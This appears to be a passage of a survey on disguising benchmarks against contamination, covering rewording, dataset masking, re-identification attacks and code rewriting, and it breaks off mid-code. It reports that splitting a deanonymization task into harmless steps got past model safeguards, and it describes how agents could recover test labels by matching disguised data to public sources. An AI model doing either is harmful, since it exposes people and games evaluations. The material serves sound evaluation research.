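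Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase has at most a third of the effect of a copy on how well a model remembers a passage. This is compatible with the evidence that rewording an exam question doesn't stop a model from using what it learned from the original, because the model can forget the wording and still remember the answer or a way to work it out.

Wording should matter most when the answer is an arbitrary fact that a model can't work out, and the results on RepliQA fit this prediction. Contamination changed 29% of results there without MPA and 13% with it, whereas on MMLU, MPA prevented only about a sixth of the changes. Translation into Chinese and back, which usually returns nearly the same English sentence, made no difference on RepliQA.

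Someone disguising a problem can therefore strengthen the disguise by sharing fewer words with the original. Asking a capable model for a paraphrase may not be enough, since GPT-4o's paraphrases were the closest to the original of those that Shilov and colleagues tried. Repetition also weakens the disguise, and the description of a popular competition recurs in many notebooks and posts. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a passage with 1,000 exact copies in a large public training set has about 4,000 more near-copies. If the effects simply add up, three paraphrases like GPT-4o's leave as much trace as one exact copy.

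### From exam questions to machine learning tasks

All of these experiments used short questions with one correct answer, which a model can memorize as a letter, a number or a few lines of code. None involved open-ended machine learning work such as a Kaggle competition, where an agent has to build a working model. Neither the 0.97 for new questions nor the failure of synonyms is therefore an estimate of how a medal rate would change.

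Rewording might still make some of what a model could remember about a competition harder to recall, if it removed the words that accompanied those details. This applies to arbitrary details like the facts in RepliQA, such as the label of a particular row or the name of the winning team. Knowledge of a winning method is less tied to particular words, and MuSR suggests that it can survive rewording. Yang and colleagues' result with untranslated options also shows how much an unchanged part, such as a competition's data files, can help a model.

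Applying the two metrics to competitions requires a clean model, one that has not seen them. GPT-4o's exposure to the 75 competitions in MLE-bench is unknown, so the fidelity of the rewritten descriptions cannot be determined.

The metrics would also need to change, because competitions are scored on a continuous scale. For such cases, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the Hamming distance with the Pearson correlation between two sets of scores. This has a serious weakness as a measure of contamination, because correlation does not detect a uniform rise in scores. Suppose a clean agent beats 40%, 55% and 70% of human teams in three disguised competitions, and after training on the public solutions it beats 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although memorization raised every score by 20 points. An evaluator would also have to report the average change.

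## Renaming columns and perturbing values in well-known datasets

Rewriting a competition's description, as Chan and colleagues did, leaves its columns and numbers unchanged, so a model could still recognize them. An evaluator can also disguise the table by renaming columns, recoding categories and slightly altering values. Contest organizers disguised data this way for human entrants long before language models could compete, and one contest measured how much the hidden information would have helped.

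### Contests that hid their data from human entrants

In 2003, a contest at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) compared methods of feature selection, which means separating the useful input columns of a table from the useless ones. Four of the five datasets came from real sources that some researchers already knew. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues report in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that the organisers concealed the identity of the datasets so that these researchers would have no advantage. The contest drew 78 research groups over 13 weeks.

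*Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark* (Guyon, 2003) describes how the organisers made the GISETTE dataset from MNIST images of handwritten fours and nines. They set the fainter pixels to zero and added columns that multiply pairs of pixels, which gave 2,500 informative columns. They then added 2,500 decoys by shuffling the values of further pixel products among the images, so that these columns carried no information about the digit. Finally, they shuffled the column order and rounded every value to one of 1,000 levels.

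The decoys mainly served to test the entrants' methods, but shuffling the columns both disguised the dataset and made the best published methods harder to apply. Guyon lists published error rates on the full ten-digit MNIST problem, from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.67%. Every listed method with an error below 1% uses the layout of the image, for example by comparing shapes or by training on slightly distorted copies. An entrant who guessed that the columns were pixels still couldn't apply these methods without working out where each pixel belonged. The disguise could therefore keep entrants from using the published methods as well as the labels, but only because it removed the pixel layout those methods needed.

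Guyon made ARCENE, a cancer dataset, by merging three collections of protein measurements and then smoothing, aligning and rescaling them. After every step, Guyon checked that the accuracy of a linear classifier had not changed significantly. This was an early check of fidelity, although it used a simple algorithm as the clean solver.

Every entrant in the 2003 contest received the disguised version, so the results could not show how much knowing a dataset's identity helped. *Agnostic learning vs. prior knowledge challenge* (Guyon, Saffari and colleagues, 2007) describes a later contest that compared results with and without that knowledge, using two versions of each of five datasets. Entrants in the "prior knowledge" track received the raw data and a full explanation of what it meant, while those in the "agnostic" track received a table of unexplained numbers. One dataset, ADA, came from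 Adult, a table of 1994 US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to Guyon's *ada_agnostic*, the organisers processed the agnostic version until its columns were uninterpretable.

In March 2007, *IJCNN 2007 Agnostic Learning vs. Prior Knowledge challenge* (Guyon, 2007) reported that using domain knowledge seemed to give better results, and extended the contest until August to see whether this held up. The advantage mostly did not last. *Analysis of the IJCNN 2007 agnostic learning versus prior knowledge challenge* (Guyon, Saffari and colleagues, 2008) reports that general-purpose methods with fairly simple features rapidly approached the best attainable performance. Generic ways of coding and smoothing the raw data helped, but building features from real domain knowledge took a lot of time and seldom improved results significantly.

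This suggests that hiding what the columns mean doesn't necessarily make a problem much harder for someone who can train models on plenty of data. It is weaker evidence about the value of a public solution, because the informed entrants were given an explanation of the data, not the test labels or a winner's code. Human entrants also wouldn't normally have memorized thousands of rows, as a language model might have.

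According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Madelon* (2008), the catalogue entry for the one artificial dataset in the 2003 contest, the organisers also revealed how they had disguised the data, but only after the contest, and the download now includes those details. Anyone who reuses GISETTE today has to assume that a language model may have been trained on text that identifies its source.

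### Testing whether a model has memorized a table

A table usually circulates as a CSV file, which is plain text with a comma between values, so a language model can memorize it like any other text. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests for this. In each, the tester shows the model part of the file and asks it to supply the missing text exactly:

- **Header test:** the model sees the first few rows and has to continue with the next ones.
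- **Row completion test:** the model sees consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to give the next row.
- **Feature completion test:** the model sees one row without its most distinctive value, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places, and has to fill it in.
- **First token test:** the model sees consecutive rows and has to give only the first token of the next one. The tester compares its accuracy with that of a statistical prediction.

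The tests work because much of a table is random. A model can learn that first-class passengers paid more, but it can't deduce the name of the next passenger in the file. The results below are for GPT-4 on six datasets that were online before 2021. Iris contains flower measurements, Wine contains chemical analyses, Diabetes contains medical records, and Housing describes California districts.

| Dataset | Header test | Rows completed | Distinctive values completed |
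|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Passed | 125 of 136 | No suitable column |
| Wine | Passed | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| Titanic | Passed | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Diabetes | Passed | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | Passed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| Housing | Passed | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |

GPT-4 had memorized essentially all of Iris and Titanic, but apparently only the beginning of Adult and Housing. Bordt and colleagues note that notebooks often print a dataset's first rows, which gives a model many more chances to learn them. Adult and Housing are also far larger than the others, with tens of thousands of rows. The first token test had similar results. On Iris, GPT-4 was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the statistical prediction, while on Adult the figures were 27% and 26%.

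GPT-3.5 showed weaker signs of memorization, completing 35 rows of Iris and 194 of Titanic. Open models had generally memorized only the first rows, except on Iris. A model can also get a few rows right by chance, since many Iris flowers have nearly the same measurements. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged each result by hand.

Passing a test is strong evidence of memorization, but failing one proves little, because the model may have memorized data that the prompt didn't elicit. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat for the column names of FICO, a credit dataset available only after registration. GPT-4 replied that it had never seen the dataset. When the prompt began with lists of column names from other datasets, GPT-4 produced the correct names for FICO. An evaluator who only asks a model whether it has seen a dataset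 may therefore wrongly conclude that it hasn't.

A model can also know a lot about a table without memorizing its rows. The earlier paper distinguishes memorization from knowledge of facts about the dataset, such as its column names, and from learning its statistical patterns. For example, given only the Housing dataset's name and column names, GPT-3.5 generated rows whose columns were correlated much as in the real data, yet only 0.1% of them copied a real row. Changing every value slightly would not affect this kind of knowledge, because it doesn't depend on exact values.

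### Four versions of the same table

Bordt and colleagues used these datasets to test how disguises affect a model's accuracy. They prepared each table in four formats, every one of which builds on the one before. This is how the first flower in Iris changes:

| Format | What the prompt says | First row | What the format removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The data is the famous Iris dataset | sepal_length 5.1, sepal_width 3.5, petal_length 1.4, petal_width 0.2, Iris-setosa | Nothing |
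| Perturbed | The same | 5.2, 3.4, 1.3, 0.2, with the same column names and label | Exact values, and any names or ID numbers |
| Task | The user wants to classify species of iris | Length of Sepal (cm) 5.21, Width of Sepal (cm) 3.43, Length of Petal (cm) 1.30, Width of Petal (cm) 0.19, Setosa | The name of the dataset and its spelling of columns and categories |
| Statistical | The user has a classification problem | X1 2.65, X2 −2.76, X3 4.69, X4 4.33, label 0 | The subject, the units and the natural scale |

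The perturbation is meant to alter at least one digit of every non-zero value while changing the value by only about 1%. This is hard when values have few significant digits. In the Iris example, the petal width of 0.2 stays the same in all five rows shown, presumably because the smallest change with one decimal place would be 50%. Changing some columns at all would alter the problem, so whoever applies the noise has to understand the data.

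Only the statistical format is a real attempt to prevent recognition. The perturbed format still names the dataset, so it tests whether the model benefits from exact values when the prompt identifies their source. The task format leaves out the dataset's name, but most data scientists would still recognize Iris from the mention of sepals and petals.

As a check, Bordt and colleagues trained two conventional algorithms on all four versions of each table. The accuracy of logistic regression, which predicts a category from a weighted sum of the columns, changed by about one percentage point at most, so the formats preserve the statistical problem.

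### What the reformatting cost

The language models in this experiment received 20 labeled rows in the prompt and had to predict the label of another row. They did not write any code or train anything, so the task was much narrower than the work an agent does in a Kaggle competition.

GPT-4's percent accuracy on the five memorized datasets in the experiment was as follows. The averages come from the rounded figures for each dataset.

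| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Average | 89.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 87.6 |

Bordt and colleagues report that adding noise and reformatting lowered accuracy on the memorized datasets by an average of 6 points. In their detailed figures, GPT-4 lost 6.4 points between the original and task formats and GPT-3.5 lost 3.0, so the reported average is closer to GPT-4's result. GPT-4 went from slightly ahead of logistic regression on average to nearly five points behind it, so anyone who tested it only on the original tables would have overrated it.

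The same changes did not reduce performance on datasets that were not freely available online before 2022. Across four of these, GPT-4 averaged 69.0% in the original format and 70.3% in the task format, while GPT-3.5 stayed at about 65%. Bordt and colleagues also found no significant change between these formats on the fifth dataset.

Titanic accounts for half of GPT-4's total drop in score. GPT-4 scored 96% on the original table, far above the 79% to 80% that conventional algorithms achieved, so it was probably recalling whether each passenger survived. Its lead over logistic regression fell from 17 points to 3 once the names and passenger numbers no longer matched the public file. Without Titanic, GPT-4's score drops by an average of 4 points from the original to the task format.

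GPT-4's results on the Diabetes dataset show that a model can memorize a table and gain almost nothing from it. GPT-4 could fill in the most distinctive value for 97% of the patients tested, but it predicted less accurately than logistic regression, and its accuracy fell by only one point in the task format. An unchanged score after a disguise is therefore weak evidence that the model hadn't memorized the data.

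ACS Income, a newer census dataset built to resemble Adult, is a useful comparison. GPT-4's accuracy on ACS Income in the four formats was 78%, 78%, 77% and 57%, close to the pattern on Adult. These results show little sign that having seen Adult in training helped GPT-4, which might be expected because it could not reproduce any of the randomly chosen rows.

Some of the smaller losses may not come from memorized rows. On the same five datasets, the open models Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B lost 3.0 and 2.8 points between the original and task formats, about as much as GPT-3.5, though open models had mostly memorized only the first rows. The name of a famous dataset might help a model recall general patterns in it, or the models might do less well with the new wording.

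Comparing the drops in accuracy on seen and unseen datasets (difference-in-differences) helps rule out awkward wording as the explanation, since it should lower accuracy on both. But the memorized datasets were also older and often easier. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that inserting datasets into the training data at random would have been better. The version of GPT-4 they used for the accuracy tests was also trained on data up to December 2023, so they can say only that they found no evidence that it had memorized the newer datasets.

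### Column names as domain knowledge

The largest drop comes with the statistical format, in which GPT-4 lost another 8.4 points on the memorized datasets. On the four unseen datasets, it lost 15.5 points, falling from 70.3% to 54.8%, even though it had no known memory of their rows. The drop on the memorized datasets therefore does not show that the anonymous columns blocked the rest of GPT-4's memory.

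Most of the knowledge the statistical format removes is legitimate. If a column gives the hours a person works each week, a model can predict that longer hours tend to go with a higher income before it has seen any examples. A human analyst would use the same knowledge, and nobody would call it contamination. The format also hides whether a higher number means a larger measurement. *Iris setosa* has the shortest petals of the three species, but the example above gives it large positive values in both petal columns, even though each column averages zero.

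Spaceship Titanic, the fifth unseen dataset, supports this explanation. It is a synthetic Kaggle dataset about passengers on a fictional spacecraft, and the only dataset on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not show the drop. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because the event and the column names are invented, so real-world knowledge is less useful to begin with.

Performance drops so much without the column names because 20 examples are too few to make up for them. Bordt and colleagues also gave the models artificial problems that consisted only of numbers. With two columns, GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression, but it fell further behind as the number of columns grew. With eight columns, it needed 200 examples to match a crude method that copies the label of the most similar example.

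A drop in accuracy on anonymous columns is therefore evidence of memorization only if a clean model keeps its accuracy on the same columns. The logistic regression check cannot show whether it would, because logistic regression never uses the column names. The statistical format preserves the original problem very well for an algorithm that sees only numbers, but poorly for a solver that also reads the column names.

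An agent in a competition usually has thousands of labeled rows and can train a conventional algorithm on them, so it should depend less on column names than GPT-4 did with 20 examples. The 2007 contest supports this, since entrants who knew what the data meant seldom did significantly better than those who didn't. But an agent may still need the names to recognize dates, combine columns sensibly or notice that a column gives away the answer. If the test is meant to measure those skills, anonymizing the columns makes it less relevant, even though it also makes memorization less of a concern.

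A compromise is to rename only the columns whose names are more distinctive than informative. The Adult dataset has a column called `fnlwgt`, an abbreviation that few other tables are likely to contain and that means almost nothing to a newcomer, so renaming it loses very little. The name `age` is informative but appears in countless datasets, so changing it would remove more information and do less to disguise the dataset.

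### Newer models

The accuracy figures above date from 2024 and cover models that are now old. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of synthetic data, applied the header test and a column-name test to newer models to help choose its datasets. GPT-4o supplied 87% of the column names in Adult and all of those in a heart disease dataset, but scored zero on the other datasets tested.

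Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, gave none of Adult's column names correctly, but it identified the table as the Adult dataset and explained that researchers use it to predict income from census data. The prompt showed the first three column names, but it also appears to have included the file name, `adult.csv`, so the model may have recognized the table from that rather than from its header. Even so, the result shows that a model can score zero on exact recall and still be quite familiar with a dataset. Jiang and colleagues also counted such familiarity as exposure, and classed Adult as a dataset that the models had seen.

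They did not test whether renaming the columns would have prevented this, and their study did not cover agents that write code. Such an agent would probably find a memorized row less useful than a remembered technique. For example, public notebooks for the Titanic competition often extract titles such as "Mrs" from the passengers' names. Perturbing the fares by 1% would not make this technique less useful, nor would renaming the name column if it still contained the titles.

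Renaming columns and perturbing values may not even hide which dataset is being used. The statistical format barely changes the number of rows, the class proportions or the strength of the correlations between columns, and an agent that can run code can measure all of these in seconds.

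## Matching a disguised dataset to its public source

An agent can measure a table's size, class proportions and correlations, then compare them with what it remembers of public datasets, or with the datasets themselves if it has internet access. Privacy researchers use the term re-identification for matching a disguised dataset, or a single record in it, to its public source. Identifying the dataset can lead the agent to a published method, and matching its rows to the public copy can give the agent the labels.

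### What renaming and rescaling leave behind

Suppose an evaluator disguises Iris by renaming its columns A to D, shuffling the rows and columns, replacing the species names with numbers and converting each measurement to an arbitrary scale. These changes preserve every property in this table. The row and class counts come from the dataset's page at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and the counts of missing and distinct values come from OpenML, another public catalogue of datasets.

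| Property | Value in Iris | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and numeric columns | 150 and 4 | Adding or dropping rows or columns |
| Class sizes | 50, 50 and 50 | Adding or dropping rows |
| Missing values | None | Deleting values |
| Distinct values in each column | 35, 23, 43 and 22 | Noise or coarser rounding |
| Correlations between columns | Six numbers, given below | Noise, or mixing the columns |

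The 150 flowers have only 22 different petal widths, so many flowers share a value, and those matches remain after the column is rescaled. In a table with missing values, the number missing from each column would also stay the same, as would the tendency of certain columns to be empty together.

The correlations are the most distinctive part. For two columns x and y with means x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

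r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

If the evaluator replaces x with ax + b, each difference x − x̄ becomes a(x − x̄). The factor a then appears both above and below the line and cancels, except that a negative a reverses the sign. For Iris, the formula gives the same six correlations in centimetres, inches or invented units:

| Pair of columns | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Petal length and petal width | 0.96 |
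| Petal length and sepal length | 0.87 |
| Petal width and sepal length | 0.82 |
| Petal length and sepal width | −0.43 |
| Petal width and sepal width | −0.37 |
| Sepal length and sepal width | −0.12 |

Reordering the four Iris columns doesn't change the six correlations between them. Reversing the scale of one column flips the signs of its three correlations but not their sizes. All four columns appear to be reversed in the most anonymous of Bordt and colleagues' four table formats, and if so, the signs stay the same too. Many statistics tutorials print these correlations under the name Iris, so a language model has probably seen them together.

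An evaluator could also take the logarithm of each column, which changes the Pearson correlations. But any transformation that keeps the values in order leaves rank correlations unchanged, so the rank correlation between sepal length and petal length stays at 0.88. Correlations also differ by class, and within *Iris setosa* the Pearson correlation between the same two columns is only 0.27.

Errors in a dataset can identify its public source. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the 35th and 38th rows of its copy of the Iris dataset differ from the measurements in Ronald Fisher's original article. Shuffling and rescaling the data don't remove these errors, so the errors could reveal which public copy the evaluator started from.

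Iris is easy to recognize because it is so famous. A less famous table may be harder to recall, but it often has more columns and so more correlations to match. A table with 30 numeric columns has 435. An agent with internet access wouldn't have to remember any of them. OpenML lists 107 properties of Iris, for example, so an agent could search for a match automatically.

### How few values single out a record

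The theory of matching individual rows comes from research on privacy. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its rating predictions. It replaced the subscribers' names with numbers. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that person's record.

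Their argument depends on sparsity. Each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of all films, and for most subscribers, no other record in the dataset is even moderately similar. A rough match to a few known ratings is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

The amount of knowledge needed can be expressed in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one subscriber out of 480,189 takes log₂(480,189), or about 18.9 bits. A fact that is true of a fraction p of subscribers supplies −log₂(p) bits. Here is a calculation with invented but plausible figures:

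- 5,000 subscribers have rated a certain film, which is about 1 in 96. Knowing that the target is one of them supplies 6.6 bits.
- Those ratings are spread evenly over 1,000 days. Knowing the target's date to within 14 days either way leaves 29 days, which supplies another 5.1 bits.
- Two such films supply 23.4 bits, or 4.5 more than necessary. On average, only about 0.04 of the other subscribers would match by chance.

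A blockbuster that a quarter of subscribers have rated supplies only 2 bits, apart from its date. The sum also assumes that the films are independent, whereas people who rate one film often rate similar ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against simply adding up the information for this reason, and measured the results directly:

| What the searcher knows | Subscribers uniquely identified |
|---|---|
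| Two ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, two of them possibly wrong, with no dates | 84% |

For the 32% whom two ratings did not identify, about 3 bits were still missing, which corresponds to roughly eight equally likely candidates.

In general, the number of known values needed to match a record grows slowly with the size of the dataset. A record that agrees with the target on fewer than half of the target's values has less than a 1 in 2 chance of agreeing on one value chosen at random, and less than a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of agreeing on m of them. With 480,189 records, 26 values are enough to bring the chance that any such record agrees on all of them below 1%. Doubling the number of records adds just one value. This is a worst case, and in practice rare films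 considerably reduce the number needed.

Narayanan and Shmatikov's method scores every record, gives more weight to rare films, and accepts the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best. It treats noise in the published data the same way as errors in the searcher's own knowledge, so it tolerates both. Netflix said it had altered some of the data, but when they obtained the real rating histories of two acquaintances, they found at most 1 of 306 ratings changed for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Publishing the records of only about an eighth of subscribers didn't help much, because the method can usually detect when the target's record is missing.

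A solver with a public copy of a machine learning dataset is in a stronger position than this searcher because it can compare a whole row instead of a few remembered ratings. Tables with dozens of columns rarely contain two identical rows, although a narrow table such as Iris isn't sparse, and some of its flowers have identical measurements.

Identifying one dataset among a million public ones takes about 20 bits of information, only slightly more than identifying one of the Netflix subscribers. If only one dataset in a thousand has the same number of rows as the disguised one, the row count alone provides about 10 of those bits.

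### The Kaggle social network contest

The closest precedent for defeating a disguise in a machine learning competition is a contest Kaggle ran from November 2010 to January 2011. The organisers had collected part of a large social network, with 1.13 million users and 7.24 million links between them, and replaced each user's name with a random number. Entrants received a further 8,960 pairs of users and had to predict which were real links. Half were real links the organisers had held back, and half were fake.

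Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) won a link prediction contest by looking up many of the answers, as they describe in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*. Someone had revealed on the contest forum that the network was Flickr, the photo-sharing site, so they did not have to identify the source from the data. They downloaded a much larger part of Flickr, with 9.1 million users and 164 million links. Their copy was about six months newer than the contest's, but it still contained 98% of the contest links that could be compared.

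They then matched the users in two steps.

The team found its first matches among the most popular users. The two copies had 27 of their top 30 users in common. Within each copy, the team measured how much the sets of followers overlapped for every pair of popular users. A pair with a large overlap in the contest data should have a similarly large overlap on Flickr. The team compared the two tables of overlaps by eye and matched 10 of the top 20 users. They later showed that a search algorithm could do this step automatically.

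**Spreading outwards.** The program took an unmatched contest user and looked for the Flickr user with the most similar set of matched neighbours. If each had three matched neighbours and two were the same people, the similarity was 2/√(3 × 3), or about 0.67. The program accepted a match if the two users shared at least four matched neighbours, the similarity was at least 0.5, and the second-best candidate scored at least 0.2 lower. Each new match helped to find others.

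This first round matched about 120,000 users, 99.3% of them correctly, in a few hours on a laptop. A second round with looser rules focused on the test set and took about 20 minutes. Together they matched 79.7% of the users in the test set. An answer can be looked up only if both users in a pair are matched, so the two rounds covered 64.7% of the test pairs, with an accuracy of 95.2%.

For the final entry, the team kept only the more reliable matches and combined three methods:

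| How the team predicted the link | Share of test pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looking it up on Flickr | 57.0% | 98.7% correct |
| Ruling it out because no combination of the likely candidates was linked | 18.7% | 98.1% correct |
| Ordinary machine learning | 24.3% | AUC of 0.881 |

AUC measures how well a method ranks real links above fake ones, with a maximum of 1. The whole entry scored 0.981 and came first among 119 teams. The runners-up scored 0.969 without looking up any answers. The winners' machine learning method scored 0.953 on the full test set, even though they had trained it on some of the recovered answers. They would probably have lost without the matching. They had told the organisers what they were doing during the contest and offered to withdraw, but the organisers let the entry stand.

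The contest shows that random ID numbers do not protect the labels once a solver has the source, and that relying on rules alone is risky. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a less honest entrant could recover the test labels, train a complicated model on them and submit it as ordinary work. Inspecting the code might not reveal this. In an agent test, the download and the matching should at least appear in the log.

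### Stronger disguises and their cost

Adding a little noise to every value removes exact matches and ties but barely changes the correlations. If the noise is independent for each column and its standard deviation is s times the column's own, it divides every correlation by 1 + s². With s = 0.05, the correlation between petal length and petal width in Iris falls from 0.963 to 0.960. With s = 0.5, it falls to 0.77, but all six correlations in the dataset still shrink in the same proportion, and noise that large also blurs the differences between the species. Narayanan and Shmatikov make the same point about film ratings, arguing that a publisher can't add enough noise to prevent matching without ruining the data for its intended use.

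Subsampling, or dropping rows, hides the row count and can hide the class sizes, but it barely changes strong correlations. In a random half of Iris, the strongest correlation, 0.96, would typically move by less than 0.01, and the weakest, −0.12, by about 0.08. The remaining rows are as easy to match as before. Subsampling also shrinks the training set, which can lower scores and make comparison with the original leaderboard unfair.

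**Rotation.** An evaluator can treat each row as a point in space and rotate all the points together, which replaces every column with a weighted mixture of all the columns. In symbols, each row x becomes Mx, where M is a matrix with MᵀM = I. The distance between any two rows x and z stays the same, because

|Mx − Mz|² = (x − z)ᵀMᵀM(x − z) = |x − z|²

A method that depends only on distances, such as copying the label of the nearest example, therefore gives the same predictions as before. Decision trees do not, because they split the data on one column at a time. If a label depends only on whether a person is over 40, a tree needs a single split on age. Rotating the age and income columns by 45 degrees gives u = (age + income)/√2 and v = (income − age)/√2, and the rule becomes u − v > 56.6. The tree can test u or v but not the difference between them, so it needs many splits to approximate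 the diagonal boundary. A neural network begins by computing weighted sums of the columns, so it can learn u − v directly.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating the training and test data together leaves its predictions unchanged. Neural networks with suitable random starting weights have this property, but ordinary decision trees do not. The property can be a disadvantage on unrotated data. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a problem where one column determines the label but the algorithm needs a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of columns. A method that selects columns well needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of columns.

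Real tables often contain many useless columns, which helps explain why tree-based models do so well on them. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets. The tree-based models performed better on tables of about 10,000 rows, even after extensive tuning of the neural networks, but the neural networks performed better when the data was randomly rotated. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced a neural network for small tables, reports a similar test in which LightGBM, a popular tree-based method, lost most of its accuracy after rotation, while a standard neural network was unaffected.

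Rotation can therefore make a published method perform poorly as well as hide the columns. Tree-based methods are common in competitions on tabular data, and an agent that recalled one of these solutions would do badly with it on the rotated table. Something similar happened when Guyon shuffled the pixels of MNIST. But rotation also changes which method works best, so neither the old leaderboard nor an agent's score on the original table is a fair comparison. Even an agent that never saw the original would lose the benefit of readable columns.

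Rotation doesn't fully hide the source, either. It preserves the row count, the class sizes and the variances along the data's principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which the points spread out most. For Iris, with each column first scaled to a variance of 1, these variances are 2.92, 0.91, 0.15 and 0.02 before and after any rotation. A solver with the original file could use the distances between rows to match a few of them, and for Iris four suitable matches would be enough to find M and undo the rotation.

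**Synthetic replacement.** The evaluator can also discard the original rows and generate new ones with similar statistics. Zhang and Coston (2026) did this in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* for a task about calls to a child-welfare hotline. They generated 30,000 records and kept the share of cases investigated close to the real figure of about 50%. They also matched the real 30% rate at which children would be referred again without an investigation, but made investigations more protective than in the real data.

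No synthetic row corresponds to a real child, so matching rows would reveal nothing. But the data contain only the relationships that the generator includes, which in the simpler version were separate effects for each column and one interaction. A solution that exploited some quirk of the real records would fail on these data, whether it came from a winning entry or the agent discovered the quirk itself. A generator that copies the original more closely also keeps more of the features that could identify it, while one that departs far enough from the original produces a new problem.

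### Whether language models see through masked data

Some of the best recent evidence comes from finance. Researchers who test whether a language model can predict share prices from old news often hide the company's name, in case the model remembers what happened next. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed names, ticker symbols, people, dates and price movements from news about large US companies. They showed each model 400 masked cases and asked it to choose the right company from four in the same sector and size group.

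The commercial models chose the correct company from four names in 62% to 74% of cases. The baseline was 28%, which someone could reach without reading the news by using only how often each company appears in it. The open model Laya scored 32%. These figures do not measure how often a model would identify the company without being given options, which is much harder.

Recognizing the company also did not clearly improve the predictions. Laya's forecasts showed the same overall pattern as those of the commercial models, and revealing the names did not improve the forecasts of the model that was best at recognizing companies. Dehkordi and colleagues caution that neither result is a direct test of memorization.

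In this field too, masking can remove useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The announcement may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but can mean something different at another company. If masking reduces both announcements to an unnamed firm laying off an unstated number of employees, a model can no longer distinguish them.

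Web search makes re-identification easier. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) gave widely available models with search tools 24 anonymized interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The models linked six of the interviews to specific published works. Li found that splitting the task into harmless-looking steps could bypass the models' safeguards. However, the interviews discussed distinctive research projects, and an unlabeled table of numbers contains fewer details to search for.

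*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) reports that every model tested could name a US census dataset from its column names and first few rows. The column names were unchanged, so this shows how easily models recognize an undisguised table.

Zhang and Coston come closest to testing a disguised dataset. Besides the synthetic hotline data, they used two public datasets and tried to make them unrecognizable. One came from a well-known study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. They renamed every column, moved the patients to a fictional Australian health network, kept 85% of the rows, dropped two columns and varied the costs by about 5%. The other came from a job-training programme. They treated it similarly and also replaced ages with age bands, added an irrelevant column and flipped 3% of the yes-or-no values about each person.

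The models received a description of each table and ten sample rows, along with a request for code to build a predictive model. Five models released in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, named a source dataset, paper or author in 276 of 1,050 answers on the healthcare data, but in only 17 of 1,050 on the job-training data.

The 26% for healthcare may overstate recognition, because anyone who builds a model to predict healthcare costs has good reason to cite the study as a warning, whether or not the data came from it. But it may also miss some cases, since a model can recognize a dataset without mentioning it. In an earlier check of older models, Zhang and Coston also looked for answers that repeated the study's main finding without naming the study. Claude Opus 4.8 gave 6 such answers out of 30 for healthcare and named a source in 2.

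No known study gives an agent a disguised machine learning dataset and tests whether it identifies the source or uses a published solution. Zhang and Coston's models saw ten rows and never ran their code, so unlike an agent in a Kaggle competition, they could not count the rows or calculate correlations in the full table.

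## Rewriting code without changing what it does

Some machine learning tasks start from an existing program, such as a training script that the agent has to repair or speed up. If the program is public, a model's training data may include it along with later fixes and improvements. An evaluator can rewrite the program so that it looks different but does the same thing. The experiments on this kind of rewriting used general programming tasks, not machine learning research.

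### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks a program without needing the correct output, by changing the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For example, the sine of x equals the sine of π − x, so a sine function that returns different values for the two must be wrong. Researchers test language models this way by applying semantics-preserving transformations to code, which change how it is written but not what it does. A model that can work out what the code does should perform equally well on both versions, so a drop in performance on the rewritten version suggests that it relied on a memorized form.

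The function below sets the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The rate rises steadily during a warm-up period and then falls to zero.

```python
def learning_rate(step, warmup, total, peak):
    if step < warmup:
        return peak * step / warmup
    elif step < total:
        return peak * (total - step) / (total - warmup)
    else:
        return 0.0
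```

The next version has new names, a block that never runs (dead code) and a nested conditional in place of the `elif` chain.

```python
def signal_level(k, first, last, top):
    if False:
        top = top / 2
    if k < first:
        return top * k / first
    else:
        if k < last:
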